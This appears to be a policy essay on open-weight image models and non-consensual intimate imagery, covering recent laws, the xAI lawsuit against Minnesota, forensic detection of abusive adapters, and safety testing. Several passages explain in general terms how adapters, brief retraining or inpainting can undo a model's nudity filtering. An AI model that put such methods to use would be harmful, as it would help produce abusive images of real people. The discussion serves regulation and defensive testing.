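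Open weights have real benefits, though Kapoor and colleagues illustrate them mainly with language models. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works and to reproduce each other's results. Companies can adapt a model without sending sensitive data to its developer. Open weights also help small firms compete, since training a large model is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. An example from image models is GIFT, whose tests of resistance to retraining required Stable Diffusion's weights.

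Few of these benefits require a model that can produce nudity, so they are a strong argument against withholding weights but a much weaker one against filtering sexual images. Filtering does make models less useful to adults who want to make lawful sexual images of themselves or of invented people, because, as Kamachee and colleagues point out, consensual and abusive images require nearly the same capabilities.

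Even an exact estimate of marginal uplift wouldn't settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their risk framework doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the harm, or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed.

### Whether one more model makes a difference

A developer may doubt that its safeguards will protect anyone when people already have Stable Diffusion and Wan on their computers. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. The argument is most convincing for a model that is no better or easier to use than those already available. Flux was better than its predecessors, and uploads of celebrity adapters jumped after its release even though Stable Diffusion had already been public for two years.

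They reply in part that early choices persist, and give the example of LAION-5B, a collection of web images that Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion. It appeared in March 2022. Researchers found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use them. This is a good reason to take care before a release. It also partly supports the argument they are answering, because the cleaned version did not change the models already in circulation.

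The rest of the reply is the comparison with online piracy, where removing search links raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. This figure is easy to misread as a fall in piracy. Suppose people buy 100 copies of a film, and the removal of links adds 12 sales, all to people who would otherwise have pirated it. The share of pirated copies that purchases replaced depends on how many there were:

with 300 pirated copies: 12 ÷ 300 = 4%

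with 60 pirated copies: 12 ÷ 60 = 20%

Others may have given up without buying anything, so piracy could have fallen further. For NCII, giving up is the only outcome that matters, and legal sales can't measure it because there is no legal product to buy instead.

The analogy is also weaker for model weights than for services. People who pirate films have to search for each new one, so missing links hinder them each time, whereas someone who downloads an image model once can use it for years. Customers of nudification websites are more like film pirates, since they need a working site and a way to pay each time they want more images. The piracy research therefore supports removing such sites from search results more strongly than it supports withholding another model.

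The evidence also concerns a change to search results. If one developer filters its model while its competitors don't, that is more like one search engine removing links while the others keep them. Users can switch, so the effect should be smaller than if all the developers filtered their models.

People who make NCII also have different motives from people who pirate films. A teenager acting on impulse may be easier to deter than someone looking for a free film, while a man fixated on a former partner may be much harder to deter. The piracy figures are strong evidence that extra effort sometimes matters, but we can't derive a percentage for NCII from them.

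The decision to release a model openly should depend partly on what the model adds to the tools people already have. If an image editor is much like the open ones already available, its developer can reasonably argue that withholding it would prevent little abuse. That argument is much weaker for the first open model that can turn a single photo into a long, convincing video. Developers should compare their models with what ordinary users can operate today, because a tool that only experts can run is not a substitute for one that anybody can use.

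### What the laws target

Legislators have written laws against publishing the images, making tools intended to create them, or offering tools without adequate safeguards. Whether a law affects open models depends largely on which of these acts it covers. The table gives one interpretation of five laws, most of which courts have hardly applied to AI models.

| Law | General open model | Adapter | Packaged service |
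|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Uncertain for weights alone; could apply to a system built on them | Uncertain | Covered if meant for NCII, or if NCII is a foreseeable result and safeguards are inadequate |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Outside the generator offence unless made for NCII | Possibly covered if made for NCII | Covered if made for NCII |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not covered | Not covered | Only if it publishes images |
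| Arkansas Act 827 | Developer may be liable if safeguards are unreasonable | Uncertain | Provider may be liable if safeguards are unreasonable |
| Minnesota HF 1606 (on hold) | Uncertain; exemption where the user needs skill | Uncertain; same exemption | Covered if it needs little skill |

The EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. It is part of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal contained no such ban, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. EU member states and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, two months after the Grok surge.

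A company breaks the new rule if it puts an AI system on the market to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers a system marketed for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company that uses someone else's system breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make such images.

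*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' explanation of these terms. The safeguards they list include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. A developer can build the first two into the weights, but can enforce the others only while it controls the system. According to the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. Legislators therefore seem to have expected the ban to affect some open releases.

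It is less clear that the ban covers weights on their own. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a Hugging Face guide, explains that a general-purpose model becomes an AI system under the Act only when someone adds components such as a user interface. By that reasoning, an adapter file isn't a system either, but a demo that runs it in a web browser probably is.

*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reported the argument that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. The ban's final wording is broader than that argument suggests, because it covers systems that nobody markets for nudification. Most of the editing models that AI Forensics tested undressed a person on a plain request, which looks very much like a foreseeable and reproducible result. Whether the demo's creator, the model's developer or Hugging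 Face would be responsible for that result is a separate question.

The effect on open models will depend heavily on what counts as a significant modification. If loading a ready-made adapter doesn't count, few open image generators could comply, because adapters can give almost any of them new abilities. If it does count, a developer might only have to make the original model refuse.

The ban also leaves out much of what alarmed people about Grok. It covers pictures that show exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts, or sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so most of Grok's bikini pictures would probably have been lawful under it.

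The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence in England and Wales concerning what it calls a "purported intimate image generator". Mai and colleagues explain that the offence depends on the intent behind the tool. It would therefore not cover the developer of a general image model, even if thousands of people misused the model. A separate 2025 law covers people who create intimate images without consent, whichever tool they use.

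In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish NCII, but not to create or possess it. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act can reduce how widely an image spreads, whichever model made it, but a man who keeps such images of a colleague on his own computer doesn't violate it.

Arkansas Act 827, from April 2025, comes closest to the view of Kamachee and colleagues. It lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of image-generation technology used to make deepfakes if the technology lacked "reasonable safeguards". The state would have to show which technology made the images, and detectors often can't identify it reliably in partly edited photos. It is also unclear what safeguards would be reasonable for downloadable weights. A court might accept filtered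 training data, or might expect the developer to have tested whether users could easily undo the filtering.

Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users nudify an identifiable person. It exempts a service if using it for this requires "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill". The exemption would seem to protect Photoshop, while the law would cover Grok and a typical nudification website.

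It is harder to tell whether the exemption applies to open models. Training an adapter and combining it with other files may take enough skill to qualify, but typing a sentence into an image editor probably doesn't. The same weights could be exempt as a bare download and covered once somebody adds a simple interface. A developer might also argue that it no longer controls copies on other people's computers. Distinguishing tools by the skill they require does fit the evidence that packaged services reach far more people than model files, but fewer tools will require skill as software improves.

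xAI sued to stop the law on 27 July 2026, five days before it took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation. A federal judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found the balance of interests heavily in the state's favour. On 2 October an appeals court blocked the law while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The court gave no reasons, so its order says little about whether the law is constitutional.

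xAI has an obvious interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are serious. The law doesn't ask whether the person consented. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who is no admirer of the company, repeats legal expert Kathryn Tewson's example of a woman who asks Grok to show her in a bikini instead of a sundress. Grok could break the law by doing so, because its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh. Masnick points out that Minnesota's supreme court upheld an earlier law on sharing intimate images partly because it was limited to images shared without consent. A revised HF 1606 could add consent and still hold services responsible for what they let users do.

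### Why "designed for" and "capable of" are hard to tell apart

Laws based on intent protect developers of general tools, but they require investigators to work out what a model is for. A seized computer may hold a model with no prompts, images or description. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions under the new generator laws in England and Wales or the United States that could serve as a guide. Future cases may rely on the file's name, its advertising or the forum where it circulated, but a careful maker can give the file a neutral name, such as "Test model", and not advertise it.

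The training data could show what a maker intended. Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular image, and it works better on small adapters than on large base models. But the investigator needs to have the suspected image, and existing methods don't consistently keep false matches low enough for a court. Showing that an adapter learned a woman's face doesn't establish intent, because an adapter for fan art has to learn the face too. The investigator would also have to show that the maker combined her likeness with sexual images during training, which is harder, and nobody yet has a reliable method for it.

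A hosting site could also examine the model's internal signals. In one approach, researchers attach an adapter to a model, feed random noise through it, and train a classifier on the resulting signals. The classifier can detect adapters specialised for abuse material without generating a picture. Mai and colleagues note that such methods recognise categories of content, not individual people. A site could use them to flag a sexual adapter, but not yet to confirm that it depicts the woman who complained.

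An image model usually doesn't store recoverable copies of its training images, which weakens the case for treating the model itself as illegal imagery. British and American guidance already treats data that someone can convert into an image, such as a zip file, as equivalent to the image, but a zip file contains a particular picture. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers recovered near copies of only 109 of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images, or about 0.03 per cent. Adapters trained on a few photos may store more, but researchers have studied them less.

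Combinations cause the most trouble. Suppose researchers try to make recognisable nude images of a consenting adult, using a base model and two adapters. One adapter adds the adult's likeness and the other adds nudity in general. These success rates are invented:

| Files used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 1% |
| Base model and nudity adapter | 2% |
| Base model and likeness adapter | 5% |
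| Base model and both adapters | 80% |

The likeness adapter alone adds 4 percentage points to the success rate and the nudity adapter alone adds 1, but together they add 79. Removing either one from the full set would prevent nearly all the successes, so either could plausibly be held responsible for most of them. A host that tested uploads one at a time would approve both files, and the maker of each could truthfully say that it had an innocent use.

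Mai and colleagues suggest two measures that could help, propensity and uplift. Propensity is how readily a model produces abusive images compared with other content. Uplift, in this narrower sense, is how much a tool improves on what people could already make. A model that turns ordinary requests into nudes has a high propensity even if its maker never mentions nudity. Neither measure proves what the maker intended, but high scores on both would make an innocent explanation less believable.

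### What lawful testing could measure

The UK law includes a testing defence that lets the government authorise organisations to check whether a system can produce NCII or child abuse material. It was not yet operational when Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026. The United States has no equivalent. The EU's recitals allow red-teaming (deliberately searching for ways to misuse a system) under the ban on child abuse material, where national law permits it.

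For adult images, researchers can already do a good deal with volunteers. The EU ban, for example, doesn't apply when the person depicted has given explicit consent. But to check whether a suspicious adapter depicts a particular victim, an investigator might have to generate new intimate images of her, which would repeat the abuse. Authorised testers will need methods that don't produce images, or strict limits on when they may produce them.

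Tests should cover the changes people could easily make to a model after downloading it. Kamachee and colleagues argue that testing only the original model's responses is not enough when the weights are open. A developer could measure how often its model produces nudity in response to plain requests, then repeat the test with popular adapters and after a fixed amount of retraining. The developer should test inpainting separately, because Mai and colleagues cite research in which inpainting brought back nudity that a model had apparently unlearned.

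The developer should run the same tests on the best open model already available. In another invented example, a new model complies with 3 per cent of plain requests, rising to 90 per cent after an hour of retraining, while the older model complies with 85 per cent without retraining. The new model would offer little to someone who doesn't know how to retrain it. But if its pictures were much more convincing, it could still attract skilled users and the operators of nudification services, who would need to retrain it only once.

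Results like these would help courts and regulators judge a developer's safeguards. Under the EU recitals, safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and Arkansas requires them to be reasonable. At present a developer can say that it filtered its data without showing that the filter made any difference. Developers could publish the success rates and the amount of retraining involved, and share the exact method only with vetted testers. In computer security, researchers usually notify the company responsible in private and wait for a fix. Mai and colleagues warn that this practice doesn't suit this field, because the operators of nudification services profit from the weakness.
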